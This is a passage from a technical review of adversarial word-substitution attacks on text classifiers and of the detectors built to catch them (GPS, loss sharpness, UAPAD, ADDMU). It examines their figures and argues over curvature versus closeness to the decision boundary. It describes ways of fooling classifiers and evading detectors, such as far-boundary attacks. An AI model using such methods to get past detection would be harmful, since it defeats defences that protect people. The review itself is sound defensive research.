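| 90th percentile | 0.134 | 67 |

These figures understate how far a real substitution moves the input, because the nearest token need not be a synonym and any other replacement is at least as far away. Zhang and colleagues certified that, within a radius of 0.002, the label stayed the same for 95 of 100 film-review sentences, even with all tokens moving at once. This result provides little evidence about word substitutions, and they state that their analysis is about continuous attacks.

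In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated the text counterpart of |r(x)| for two older kinds of network, convolutional networks and LSTMs (which read a text word by word). Their maximal safe radius is the largest distance that the embeddings of chosen words can move, in any direction, without changing the label. Calculating it exactly is infeasible, so they set lower and upper bounds on it. The lower bound is a radius within which they can guarantee the label at every point, including points that don't correspond to words. The upper bound is the distance to the nearest replacement word they found that changes the label.

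For single words, the average lower limits ranged from 0.001 to 0.055 of the diameter of the embedding space, and the average upper limits from 0.65 to 0.99. Most of this gap is an artefact, because La Malfa and colleagues entered the full diameter wherever the search found no word that changed the label. For news headlines with one set of embeddings, the search succeeded for 34.0% of words, and the average upper limit was 0.679. If the other 66% of words each contributed 1, the words where it succeeded contributed about 0.056 on average. The same arithmetic gives 0.04 to 0.06 for all their results on headlines and short film reviews, where the lower limits are 0.001 to 0.008. So the nearest word that changes the label is roughly 5 to 60 times as far away as the guarantee reaches. The boundary lies somewhere in between, and because the guarantees are cautious, it may be much closer to that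 word than to the edge of the guaranteed region.

Some of their results also show why a short distance in this space may not correspond to a small change in meaning. In the review "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", they replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and the label changed from negative to positive. A reader might well agree that the opinion had changed. They point out that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, places words that occur in similar contexts close together, so "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. The nearest text across the boundary may therefore not be an adversarial example, because its label should change.

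How large a radius of 0.001 is depends on the distances between words in the same model. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, trained a toy classifier of toxic comments with 32-dimensional word embeddings. In this model, 0.001 is enough to reach the closest pairs of synonyms, and 0.005 is well within the range of synonym distances. Thapliyal could guarantee that the label stays the same within a radius of 0.001 for only 25.7% of correctly classified comments in a version trained to make such guarantees easier, and for 0.3% in an ordinary version. At 0.002, the figures were 12.7% and zero. Thapliyal also warns against using synonym distances to measure how hard an attack is, because swapping one word for a synonym changes one position in the text, while the guarantee covers changes to every position at once.

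The evidence on larger models is more qualitative. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that some pairs of tokens have nearly the same embedding, such as "hi" with and without a leading space, or certain punctuation marks. Swapping these hardly affects the model's output, but only a small fraction of all possible swaps are this harmless. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports a related result in a version of Llama trained for reasoning. Embeddings optimised to disrupt the model were often further from the nearest real token than they could be moved without losing their effect.

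### How far a local description reaches

Curvature is part of a second-order approximation of how a score changes near a given point. The approximation is the sum of a gradient term proportional to the length of the step and a Hessian term proportional to the square of that length. It leaves out terms in the cube and higher powers.

A quadratic approximation that works very well within the usual radius can be useless for a single-word swap. Suppose that for a step of 0.002 in BERT-tiny, the linear term changes a score by 0.02, the quadratic term by 0.0002 and the cubic term by 0.00002. Ignoring the cubic term then causes an error of about a thousandth of the change. Swapping a word for its nearest neighbour, at the median distance, is a step 53 times as long. In the same direction, the three terms would contribute 1.06, 0.56 and 2.98, so the ignored term would be the largest. The numbers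 are invented, but the three terms do grow in proportion to the step length, its square and its cube.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem with two of BERT-tiny's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Within a radius of 0.002 around a sentence, both heads passed every test of stability. The researchers then tested the region spanned by five paraphrases of the same sentence, for three sets of paraphrases. One head's most-attended token was certifiably stable in 43% to 57% of cases, and the other's in 0% to 57%. These tests measured the stability of attention rather than labels, and most points in the paraphrase region are not texts either, but the results illustrate how little a very local test can show about rewording.

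Local approximations can also stay accurate over larger changes than one might expect. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scales down the activity of one token in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and compares the resulting drop in the log-probability of the correct answer with a prediction from the gradient alone. On eight worked solutions to maths problems, the median drop was within about 10% of the prediction. This result covers only the quarter of cases with the largest effects, and a median can hide large errors. Scaling down a token's activity is also a simpler change than replacing the token with another word, because it follows a straight line that the gradient already describes.

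Gradients help attackers choose words. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses an attack on GPT-2 that shortlists tokens from the vocabulary by gradient, then chooses between them using the model's output on each one. The second step suggests that the gradient's linear estimate is good enough to rank candidates but too rough to rely on by itself. The researchers also pair each successful swap with a random token in the same position, which is a sensible control, since changing the token at all may cause much of the damage.

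### What a geometry-guided attack shows about curvature

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, adapted DeepFool to text. Their attack works with the single vector that the network's encoder computes for the whole text, rather than with token embeddings, and favours synonyms that move this vector towards the nearest point on the boundary. They tested it on IMDB film reviews and on news articles, with a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent one (RNN), and compared it with PWWS, an earlier attack guided by the classifier's probabilities.

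| Data and network | Success, geometry-guided | Success, PWWS | Words replaced, geometry-guided | Words replaced, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 96.1% | 89.0% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| IMDB, RNN | 99.1% | 84.1% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| News, CNN | 86.5% | 86.0% | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| News, RNN | 87.1% | 79.9% | 14.9% | 15.3% |

The attack works, although against the CNN trained on news it replaced far more words than PWWS to reach almost the same success rate. Its success suggests that decision boundaries have practical meaning for text.

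It isn't evidence of curvature, however. Meng and Wattenhofer's published examples suggest that the boundary is flat in the space they use, although they draw it as a curve. If the last step of a two-class network is linear, the logarithm of the odds of the true class is proportional to the distance from the boundary. The film reviews they print fit this rule with a constant of about 2.1, allowing for rounding. The one exception is a review in which "wordy" replaces "tedious". The paper reports that the distance changes from 2.45 to −1.89, but the new probability of 40.21% implies −0.19, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

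With two classes and a flat boundary, the synonym that moves the text furthest towards the boundary is also the one that most lowers the probability of the true class. The geometry then adds no information beyond the probabilities, so the advantage of Meng and Wattenhofer's attack over PWWS on IMDB probably comes from something else. The attack runs every candidate through the encoder, so it doesn't need a local approximation to predict the effect of a swap. Any curvature of the boundary in the space of token embeddings would come from the encoder, whose curvature Meng and Wattenhofer did not measure.

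Their examples are more informative about the closeness explanation. In one news article, replacing "killer" with "slayer" moved the text from 1.59 units on the correct side of the boundary to 1.60 units on the wrong side, and the probability of the true class fell from 98.2% to 1.6%. In another, a single synonym moved the text from 2.64 units on the correct side to 0.98 on the wrong side. Across the six examples, with the decimal point corrected, the adversarial text's distance past the boundary was between 8% and 101% of the original text's distance from it. An image attack can stop almost exactly at the boundary, but a word-substitution attack has to replace whole words and may overshoot. Six examples chosen for illustration can't show how common this is, but they do show that an adversarial text isn't necessarily close to the boundary. The closeness explanation therefore needs to be checked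 for text, even if it holds for images.

### Text versions of the 2018 measurements

The most direct test would be to repeat Fawzi and colleagues' image analysis on text, by finding the boundary point nearest to each text in the space of token embeddings and computing the principal curvatures there. A text of 128 tokens, each represented by 768 numbers, has 98,304 dimensions, fewer than the roughly 150,000 input dimensions of the ImageNet networks, and averaging over random directions would again give the mean curvature. Many transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, use a smooth alternative to ReLU, so the estimates would depend less on the step size.

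The results would have to be compared with the distances between words. A swap of length L along the boundary, in a direction with curvature κ, brings the boundary closer by about κL²/2, as long as the second-order approximation holds that far. If κL²/2 is much less than the text's distance to the boundary, the boundary is effectively flat for that swap, even if it curves sharply in other directions.

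Testing for shared curved directions is harder. Jetley and colleagues caution that principal directions belong to one point on a boundary, and that there is no general reason for the tangent planes at different points to coincide. Text adds to the difficulty because inputs differ in length, and the third token of one review does not correspond to the third token of another. Researchers could instead look for shared directions within the embedding of a single token, or in a later representation where every text has one vector of the same length. They could then check whether the vectors of successful word swaps lie along these directions more often than those of harmless swaps.

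The sign test might be more informative for text than for images. For images, the sign flips automatically when an attack takes the shortest route. A word swap rarely takes the shortest route, so the nearest stretch of boundary may be different after the swap, and the sign could stay the same. If the boundary nevertheless curved around adversarial texts much more often than around ordinary texts at the same distance, that would be good evidence for the curvature explanation.

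A brief search found no study with any of these three measurements on a transformer text classifier, though one may exist. Research on language models also uses "curvature" in senses unrelated to decision boundaries. In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025), it means how sharply a token's embedding turns from one layer to the next. In detectors of machine-written text, "probability curvature" means how far a passage's probability under a language model falls after slight rewording.

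## The case that adversarial text is unstable too

There may be no curvature measurements for text classifiers, but several research groups have measured how strongly classifiers react to changes in adversarial text. They mask words, replace them or shift their embeddings, then check whether the label, score or internal representation changes more than it would for ordinary text. It usually does, though not necessarily for the reason the researchers give.

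### Word frequency and deleted words

The early detectors relied on simple signs of tampering. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, noticed that word-substitution attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. Their detector swaps rare words for common synonyms and flags the text if the model's confidence in its label falls by more than a set amount. On film reviews it reached an F1 score of up to 91.4%. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are adversarial with the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags.)

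In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) remove each word of a text in turn and record the margin, which is the score of the predicted label minus the highest score of any other label. A small classifier then uses the sorted margins to predict whether the text is adversarial. Its F1 ranged from 68.5% to 95.9%, depending on the data, the model and the attack.

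One of their examples is a negative film review. The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the model then labelled the review positive. The table shows the margin for whichever label the model gave the full text.

| Word removed | Margin, original review | Margin, adversarial review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
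| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either substitute restores the original label, as expected. More surprisingly, removing "absolutely", a word the attack didn't change, cuts the adversarial review's margin by four-fifths but hardly affects the original's. The adversarial review was also well past the boundary, since its margin of 4.02 corresponds to 98% confidence. This is a single example the researchers chose as an illustration, but it suggests the score can become unstable throughout a text, not only at the words the attacker changed.

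### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Tuck and Verma's detector, Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), measures changes in a text's embedding instead of its score. It was published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Tuck and Verma credit the claim about highly curved regions to Fawzi and colleagues and to Bell and colleagues, and extend it to the model's internal representations. If adversarial text is unstable there too, masking an important word should shift an adversarial text's embedding more than an ordinary text's.

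GPS first computes an embedding e for the whole text by averaging the last-layer embeddings of its tokens. It then ranks the words by importance, which the main version measures by gradient length. This version calculates the loss as though the predicted label were correct, then finds the gradient of that loss with respect to each token's input embedding. A long gradient means that a small change to the embedding would strongly affect the loss. If a word has several tokens, GPS adds up the lengths of their gradients. Tuck and Verma also tried two rankings based on the model's attention weights, and a random selection as a control.

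Next, GPS takes the K most important words, usually 20, and masks them one at a time. Each masked version k has its own embedding ẽ_k. The sensitivity of the word is the cosine distance between the two embeddings:

s_k = 1 − (e · ẽ_k) / (|e| |ẽ_k|)

The distance is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The last step is a detector, a small neural network called a BiLSTM that reads a sequence in both directions and has about 257,000 parameters. For each word in the text, it receives the importance score and the sensitivity, or zeros if the word wasn't among the top K. It is trained on labelled examples of ordinary and adversarial text. GPS needs no changes to the classifier it protects, but it does need examples of successful attacks for training and access to the classifier's embeddings and gradients.

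In the extended version of the paper, Tuck and Verma illustrate the method with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attacker replaces "awful" with "terrible". Masking "film" in the adversarial version gives a sensitivity of 0.010, and masking "severely" gives 0.012. Masking "terrible" gives 0.028, twice the 0.014 for "awful" in the original sentence. Because "terrible" stands out, the BiLSTM classifies the sentence as adversarial. Masking "awful" turns the embedding by 9.6 degrees, and masking "terrible" turns it by 13.6 degrees. Sensitivity is a cosine distance, which grows roughly with the square of the angle when the angle is small, so twice the sensitivity means an angle only about 40% larger.

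The figures 0.014 and 0.028 are also the averages in the paper's main results, so the example may be schematic rather than a measurement of this sentence.

### Results on 18 combinations

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews and AG News articles, with two transformer classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used three attacks. TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms, BERT-Attack uses a language model to find substitutes that fit the context, and DeepWordBug introduces typing errors. This gave 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, each with 5,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing.

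| Words masked | Average ratio | Mean sensitivity, adversarial text | Mean sensitivity, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gradients | 1.93 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Highest attention | 1.91 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 1.84 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Random | 1.88 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

The overall ratio was about 1.9, and adversarial text was more sensitive in 88.9% of the experiments. Tuck and Verma don't identify the exceptions, which make up one experiment in nine, but an explanation that treats instability as a basic property of adversarial text should account for them.

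With gradient ranking, the detector's accuracy ranged from 0.755 to 0.968. For each attack, the table gives the average over the six combinations of dataset and model.

| Attack | Random masking | Gradient ranking | Range with gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.710 | 0.832 | 0.755–0.870 |
| TextFooler | 0.783 | 0.894 | 0.859–0.919 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.834 | 0.929 | 0.895–0.968 |

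Detection accuracy averaged 88.5% overall, consistent with the abstract's figure of "over 85%", but it was below 85% in five of the six BERT-Attack settings. BERT-Attack selects substitutes that fit their context, so the adversarial texts that read most naturally may be the hardest to detect.

GPS works well with few masked words: masking five gave more than 98% of the performance of masking fifty. Gradient ranking was also the best way to find the words the attacker had changed. On Yelp reviews with up to six altered words, it placed over 80% of them in the top 20. Rankings that found more of the altered words usually led to more accurate detection, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. On long film reviews with typing errors, detection was about 93% accurate even when the masked words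 were chosen at random, so the detector evidently didn't need to find the misspelt words.

A detector that recognised a property common to all adversarial text should also work on attacks it has never seen. GPS often did. After training on TextFooler, its F1 was 0.915 on DeepWordBug and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. But after training on DeepWordBug, its F1 was only 0.649 on BERT-Attack, compared with 0.943 on DeepWordBug itself. If half the test texts were adversarial, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.667. Tuck and Verma say GPS failed here because transfer from a weaker attack to a stronger one is inherently limited. The detector could equally have learned how misspellings change an embedding, which is of little use against fluent substitutes.

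### What random masking implies

Tuck and Verma take the similar ratios for all four ways of choosing words as a sign that instability is "an intrinsic property of adversarial examples". The result for randomly chosen words rules out the ranking method as the source of the difference, but it also conflicts with their explanation that the altered words are disproportionately sensitive.

Suppose an attacker changes 10% of the words in a text, and the other 90% are as sensitive as words in ordinary text, at 0.013. For random masking to average 0.026, the altered words would need a sensitivity of 0.143, eleven times the normal level. A ranking that selected altered words three times as often as chance would then average about 0.052. The gradient ranking is much better than chance at finding altered words in long reviews, yet it averaged only 0.028. The extra sensitivity must therefore be spread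 over many words that the attacker left alone, as it was in the review from Mosca and colleagues. Tuck and Verma could check this by reporting sensitivity separately for altered and unaltered words.

Another problem is that random masking produced nearly the same sensitivity ratio as gradient ranking, but its detection accuracy was 11 points lower on average. These two versions of GPS select different words and also give the BiLSTM different importance scores. The scores from gradient ranking are informative, while in the random version every selected word has a score of 1.

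The gradient scores depend on how confident the classifier is. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin, and its slope is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted label. If the margin is equally sensitive to the embeddings in two texts, the gradients will be ten times as long for a text labelled with 90% confidence as for one labelled with 99%. The BiLSTM can therefore detect low confidence from the importance scores alone. The paper doesn't test GPS with only the sensitivities or only the importance scores, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. This makes the detector's accuracy weaker evidence for unstable embeddings than the sensitivity averages are.

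### Unusual wording or closeness to the boundary

The study doesn't measure the boundary's curvature or the texts' distance from it. It keeps only successful attacks, so every adversarial text has been both edited and misclassified, while the ordinary texts are unedited and mostly classified correctly. A difference between the groups could come from unusual wording, closeness to the boundary, or something more specific to adversarial examples, such as curvature.

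Unusual wording is a plausible cause because a transformer computes each word's embedding from its context. A strange word can alter the embeddings of its neighbours, and may leave the model more dependent on the familiar words that remain. There is good evidence that adversarial texts are oddly worded. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to recognise them without disturbing the text, using nine attacks on three datasets. One method measured how improbable a text was according to the language model GPT-2. When random pairs of one adversarial and one ordinary text were compared, it gave the adversarial text the more suspicious score in about 76% to 78% of them, where guessing would achieve 50%. GPT-2 has no information about the attacked classifier's boundary, so at least part of the difference between adversarial and ordinary text must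 be in the wording.

Their main detector did better, at 92% to 93%. It checks how far a text's embedding lies from the centre of the training texts with the same label. The result fits either explanation, because a text could be on the edge of its class through odd wording or because it is close to the next class. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a similar idea, that adversarial texts lie away from the surface where normal texts lie.

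Closeness to the boundary can't explain the GPS results alone, because it makes the label easier to change but doesn't make the embedding move further. Training may explain the extra movement, since it tends to pull embeddings of the same class together and push those of different classes apart. The same small edit would then move an embedding very little within a class but much further in the space between classes. For example, suppose one coordinate of the embedding is tanh(u), where u is the total evidence in favour of a label. This function is steep around zero, where the boundary lies, and levels off towards 1. Masking a word that contributes 0.1 to u shifts the coordinate by 0.008 if u was 2, but by 0.045 if u was 1, which is nearly six times as far. This difference doesn't require a curved boundary.

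Tuck and Verma could tell these explanations apart by adding comparison groups. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the sensitivity of texts that still have the right label.

| Comparison group | Unusual wording | Closeness | Something specific to adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, far from the boundary | High | Normal | Normal |
| Unedited, close to the boundary | Normal | High | Normal |
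| Edited, close to the boundary | High | High | Normal |

The last group is the most important control. Its texts should match the adversarial ones in length, margin, and the number and rarity of substitutes. If the adversarial texts were still clearly more sensitive, neither wording nor closeness to the boundary would be enough to explain the difference. Testing some ordinary texts that the classifier mislabels without any attack would also help show whether the instability comes with any mistake.

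It is easy to edit a text without changing the label a model gives it, even when the new words are rarer than those used in a real attack. As a baseline, Mozes and colleagues replaced random words in IMDB reviews with random synonyms. These substitutes were typically about 67 times rarer than the original words, compared with 12 times for the PWWS attack. Yet the random synonyms reduced RoBERTa's accuracy only from 93.4% to 87.3%, while PWWS reduced it to 41.0%. Removing the rare wording from attacks is harder, because they became much weaker when Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as common as the original words.

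To match the groups on wording, one could estimate how out of place each word is with the tool used in *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained to spot replaced words. The *RTD-Guard* detector masks the most suspicious words and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its label changes sharply. It combines both ordinary explanations, since it looks for unusual wording and assumes that attacks often push a text only just past the boundary. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) also provides some direct evidence that edits designed to trigger attack detectors can do so while the classifier's answer stays correct.

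### Loss sharpness

Other detectors shift a text's embeddings directly, which is closer to a geometric measurement than masking words is. *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a small shift can raise the loss, treating the predicted label as correct. The method uses projected gradient descent, as some attacks on images do, to search a small ball around the text's embeddings for the point with the greatest loss. The increase in loss is the text's sharpness, and the detector flags a text whose sharpness exceeds a threshold.

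A search with a fixed number of steps gets closer to the maximum for some texts than for others, which makes their sharpness hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate how far each search still has to go, shorten the steps as it progresses, and stop every search at about the same level. (Their printed formula sets the step size to the smaller of zero and a positive number, which would prevent the search from starting, so they must have meant the larger.) Without this adjustment, accuracy against BERT-Attack fell by 9 to 11 points.

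The table shows how often an adversarial text was sharper than an ordinary one, again over random pairs, with BERT as the classifier. SST-2 is a collection of short film reviews. TextFooler-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules for preserving meaning and grammar.

| Data | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextFooler-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.7% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 75.1% |
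| IMDB | 94.5% | 96.0% | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| AG News | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 72.8% |

These results are strong except in the last column, but the false alarms are a bigger concern in practice. When Zheng and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of adversarial texts, the detector also flagged 4% to 5% of ordinary AG News articles, 14% to 20% of IMDB reviews and 16% to 32% of SST-2 reviews, depending on the attack.

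Loss sharpness measures a total rise in loss, which includes the effect of a plain slope, so it can be high next to a perfectly flat boundary. It is easy to mistake for curvature of the boundary, and Tuck and Verma describe the method as measuring the curvature of the loss landscape. In a linear classifier with two classes, a disturbance that lowers the margin m by 3 raises the loss ln(1 + e^−m) by 0.017 if the margin was 7, and by 1.81, more than a hundred times as much, if it was 1. The boundary is flat in both cases, and the two texts differ only in their distance from it.

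Zheng and colleagues attribute the instability to adversarial texts' closeness to the decision boundary. They argue that training lowers the loss of ordinary texts and so moves them away from the boundary, while attacks stop once they have fooled the model and often produce "just-cross-boundary adversarial samples". Their results show that the loss is unstable around adversarial text, but don't support curvature over closeness as the explanation.

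The weak results for TextFooler-adj are harder to interpret. Its texts were harder to detect, although its stricter rules allow fewer substitutes and so might be expected to leave successful texts closer to the boundary, where detection is easier. Odd wording might therefore contribute to sharpness as well. However, a strict attack may succeed mainly on texts that were already close to the boundary, in which case the results depend on how the researchers chose the ordinary texts for comparison. Colombo and colleagues, using a different detector, found TextFooler-adj especially easy to recognise on SST-2, so it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from this attack.

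Tuck and Verma compared the sharpness detector with GPS. In their own table, the sharpness detector was more accurate than GPS with gradient ranking in five of the 18 settings, all with film or business reviews. Four of the five were against BERT-Attack, and the sharpness detector averaged 0.851 accuracy against that attack, compared with 0.832 for GPS. TextShield, an older gradient-based detector, narrowly beat GPS in the other two BERT-Attack settings, so GPS wasn't the most accurate detector in any of the six. Against typing errors, GPS was clearly better than the sharpness detector, at 0.929 to 0.849.

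The two detectors also fail under different conditions. The sharpness detector's F1 stayed between 0.829 and 0.839 when Tuck and Verma changed the attack, including from DeepWordBug to BERT-Attack, where GPS failed. But its F1 dropped from 0.913 to 0.755 when they moved the detector from Yelp to IMDB, while GPS's performance hardly changed. This roughly fits the closeness explanation. Different attacks leave texts at similar distances from the boundary, but a threshold that suits one classifier's loss may be wrong for another's.

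### A universal perturbation as a test

*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presents UAPAD, a detector that adds the same vector to the embeddings of every text and checks whether the label changes. The vector is a universal perturbation, like the ones that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied for images. Universal perturbations are normally used to attack models, but UAPAD uses a weakened one that should change the labels of adversarial texts without changing those of ordinary texts.

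Gao and colleagues compute the vector without the classifier's training data. They start from texts in an unrelated dataset and adjust the embeddings until the classifier assigns each one a label with more than 85% confidence. They then search for a single vector δ of fixed length that raises the loss as much as possible when added to all of these embeddings, and stop once most of the labels have changed to the same one. To test a new text x, they compare the labels of x and x + 0.5δ, and flag the text if they differ. The two labels can be computed at the same time, so the test adds little time. Checking 1,500 short reviews took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 seconds for ordinary classification.

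The test assumes that adversarial texts lie nearer to the boundary, which Gao and colleagues attribute to attacks trying to keep them similar to the originals. The test can work even if the boundary is flat, since a fixed step in one direction will cross it from nearby and fall short from further away.

But a flat boundary between two classes can't explain all of UAPAD's results. A single vector would push every text towards the same side of such a boundary, for example "favourable", and could never change the label of a text that the classifier had already labelled favourable. If the adversarial texts were evenly divided between the labels, UAPAD would miss half of them, and its accuracy couldn't exceed 75% on a test set that was half adversarial. It reached 81% to 87% on the two sets of film reviews. Either the effect of the vector depends on the text, which would require some non-linearity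 in the classifier, or the method uses a separate vector for each label, although Gao and colleagues describe only one.

UAPAD was also tested with failed attacks included among the adversarial texts, so its results partly test the unusual-wording explanation. The table shows the range of accuracy across PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

| Data | Successful attacks only | Failed attacks included |
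|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 82.5–87.4% | 78.8–84.9% |
| IMDB | 81.2–84.1% | 77.5–79.3% |
| AG News | 94.4–95.8% | 86.3–92.0% |

Gao and colleagues list results for four older detectors against BERT, with failed attacks included. Almost all of those numbers also appear in the paper by Zheng and colleagues, which shares several authors, but there they are results for RoBERTa. Two different experiments are very unlikely to match to the decimal place so often, so at least one of the tables is probably mislabelled. This doesn't affect UAPAD's own accuracy, but it makes the size of its advantage over the older detectors uncertain.

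UAPAD's accuracy fell by 2.5 to 8.1 points once the failed attacks were included. If editing alone made a text unstable, there should have been little or no drop. If only successful attacks were unstable, UAPAD would flag failed attacks no more often than ordinary texts, and the drop would depend on how many attacks failed. For TextFooler on AG News, a failure rate of 16% would account for the entire 7.2-point drop. Gao and colleagues don't give the failure rates, so we can't tell from their results how often UAPAD flagged texts whose edits didn't change the label. Even with those rates, failed attacks would be an imperfect control, because an attack that lowers the classifier's confidence step by step and then runs out of synonyms leaves a text that is both oddly worded and close to the boundary.

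## Whether instability survives a stronger attacker

Most attacks on text classifiers stop as soon as the label changes. The wrong label then tends to have low confidence, because the last word swap was only just enough to change it. A detector can therefore do well by flagging low-confidence texts, even if it was designed to measure something else. An attacker can remove that clue by searching a little longer.

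Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found that two detectors depended heavily on this clue. The first, RDE, from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022), fits a bell-shaped distribution to the last-layer embeddings of each class's training texts and flags any text that is improbable under it. The second, DIST, is a baseline that Yin and colleagues designed. It compares a text's distance from its nearest training texts in the predicted class with its distance from those in other classes. The probabilities of the top two classes were much closer together in the adversarial texts that RDE caught than in those it missed.

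### Far-boundary adversarial examples

Yin and colleagues then tested the detectors on far-boundary adversarial examples, which the model mislabels with high confidence. They used the same attacks as before but let each search run until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9. For SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they set the threshold at 0.7. They chose these thresholds so that the model's average confidence on the adversarial examples would be about the same as on ordinary texts.

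One of their examples is a news item about "Spike TV's Video Game Awards Show", which the model originally classified with 93% confidence. The ordinary attack changed one word, replacing "Video" with "tv", and stopped at a wrong label with 57% confidence. The longer search also changed only one word, replacing "Game" with "play", and reached 90%.

The extra confidence lowered TextFooler's success rate only slightly, from 95.1% to 94.8% on the short film reviews of SST-2 and from 96.7% to 91.4% on SNLI. TextFooler also needed 4% to 19% more queries, depending on the dataset. Success rates fell further for weaker attacks. On SNLI, the rate for an attack that makes spelling mistakes, which Yin and colleagues call Pruthi after its first author, fell from 74.4% to 50.9%.

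Yin and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each adversarial text kept the meaning of the original. The average fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 for SST-2, and from 4.11 to 4.08 for Yelp reviews. An automatic grammar checker found slightly more errors in the far-boundary texts.

These ratings don't establish that the correct label stayed the same. In a separate check on ordinary attacks, crowdworkers relabelled the altered reviews. For an attack called BAE on SST-2, they thought the sentiment had reversed in 60% of the texts that Yin and colleagues' detector missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. In one case, the attack changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". Such a text isn't an adversarial example, because the classifier's new label is right. Yin and colleagues didn't repeat this check on far-boundary texts, where the problem could be worse because changing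 a review's actual sentiment may be the easiest way to make a model confident in the new label.

### What the fall in F1 means

The table shows how the two detectors performed against TextFooler, with BERT as the classifier. In each cell, the first figure is for the ordinary attack and the second for the far-boundary version. Yin and colleagues set the detection threshold so that 10% of ordinary texts caused false alarms. AUC is the probability that a random adversarial text gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary text.

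| Detector and data | Adversarial texts caught | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDE, SST-2 | 62.9% → 31.9% | 72.8 → 45.0 | 86.5 → 81.5 |
| RDE, Yelp | 72.0% → 31.5% | 79.2 → 44.6 | 89.6 → 82.7 |
| DIST, SST-2 | 64.0% → 20.7% | 73.4 → 26.3 | 87.9 → 81.6 |
| DIST, Yelp | 73.8% → 54.8% | 80.3 → 64.3 | 90.6 → 86.2 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that both detectors did worse than random guessing, which they give an F1 of 50. That is the score for flagging half of all texts at random when half are adversarial, which produces a false-alarm rate of 50%, not 10%. Random guessing with 10% false alarms would catch 10% of the adversarial texts, for an F1 of about 17. Every detector in the table beats that, and DIST on Yelp stays above 50. An AUC of over 80 is also far above the 50 expected from guessing.

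The damage is still serious. At the same false-alarm rate, RDE caught about half as many adversarial texts as before on SST-2, and fewer than half as many on Yelp. Much of this drop doesn't show up in AUC, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms to be acceptable.

Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against an attacker who keeps going after the label changes, and reported only a moderate loss. On long film reviews, RDE's AUC fell by 3 to 6 points. Yin and colleagues later described the problem as more severe, although they found a similar drop in AUC of 1 to 7 points under TextFooler. The loss looks larger in their paper mainly because they also report F1 at a fixed false-alarm rate.

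Yoo and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adjusting the classifier with 80 adversarial texts that the detector had already caught. They also found that an attacker with full access to the model could evade RDE, although the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and differed more in meaning from the originals.

### Instability under random masking

RDE and DIST don't disturb the text, so we can learn little about instability from their decline. Yin and colleagues' own detector, ADDMU, disturbs both the text and the model, and computes a score from each. For the first score, it makes 100 copies of the text with between 10% and 40% of the words masked at random, then averages 1 − p across the copies, where p is the probability of the original label. For the second, it switches off a random fifth of the model's internal units, ten times, and measures how much the output probabilities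 vary. It then converts both scores to p-values and combines them.

ADDMU lost much less performance than the other two. Yin and colleagues write that it kept more than 90% of its performance on far-boundary examples. With BERT, this is true for AUC in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and for F1 in 11 of them. In the other five, which are all four attacks on SNLI and one on SST-2, F1 fell to between 79% and 86% of its earlier value.

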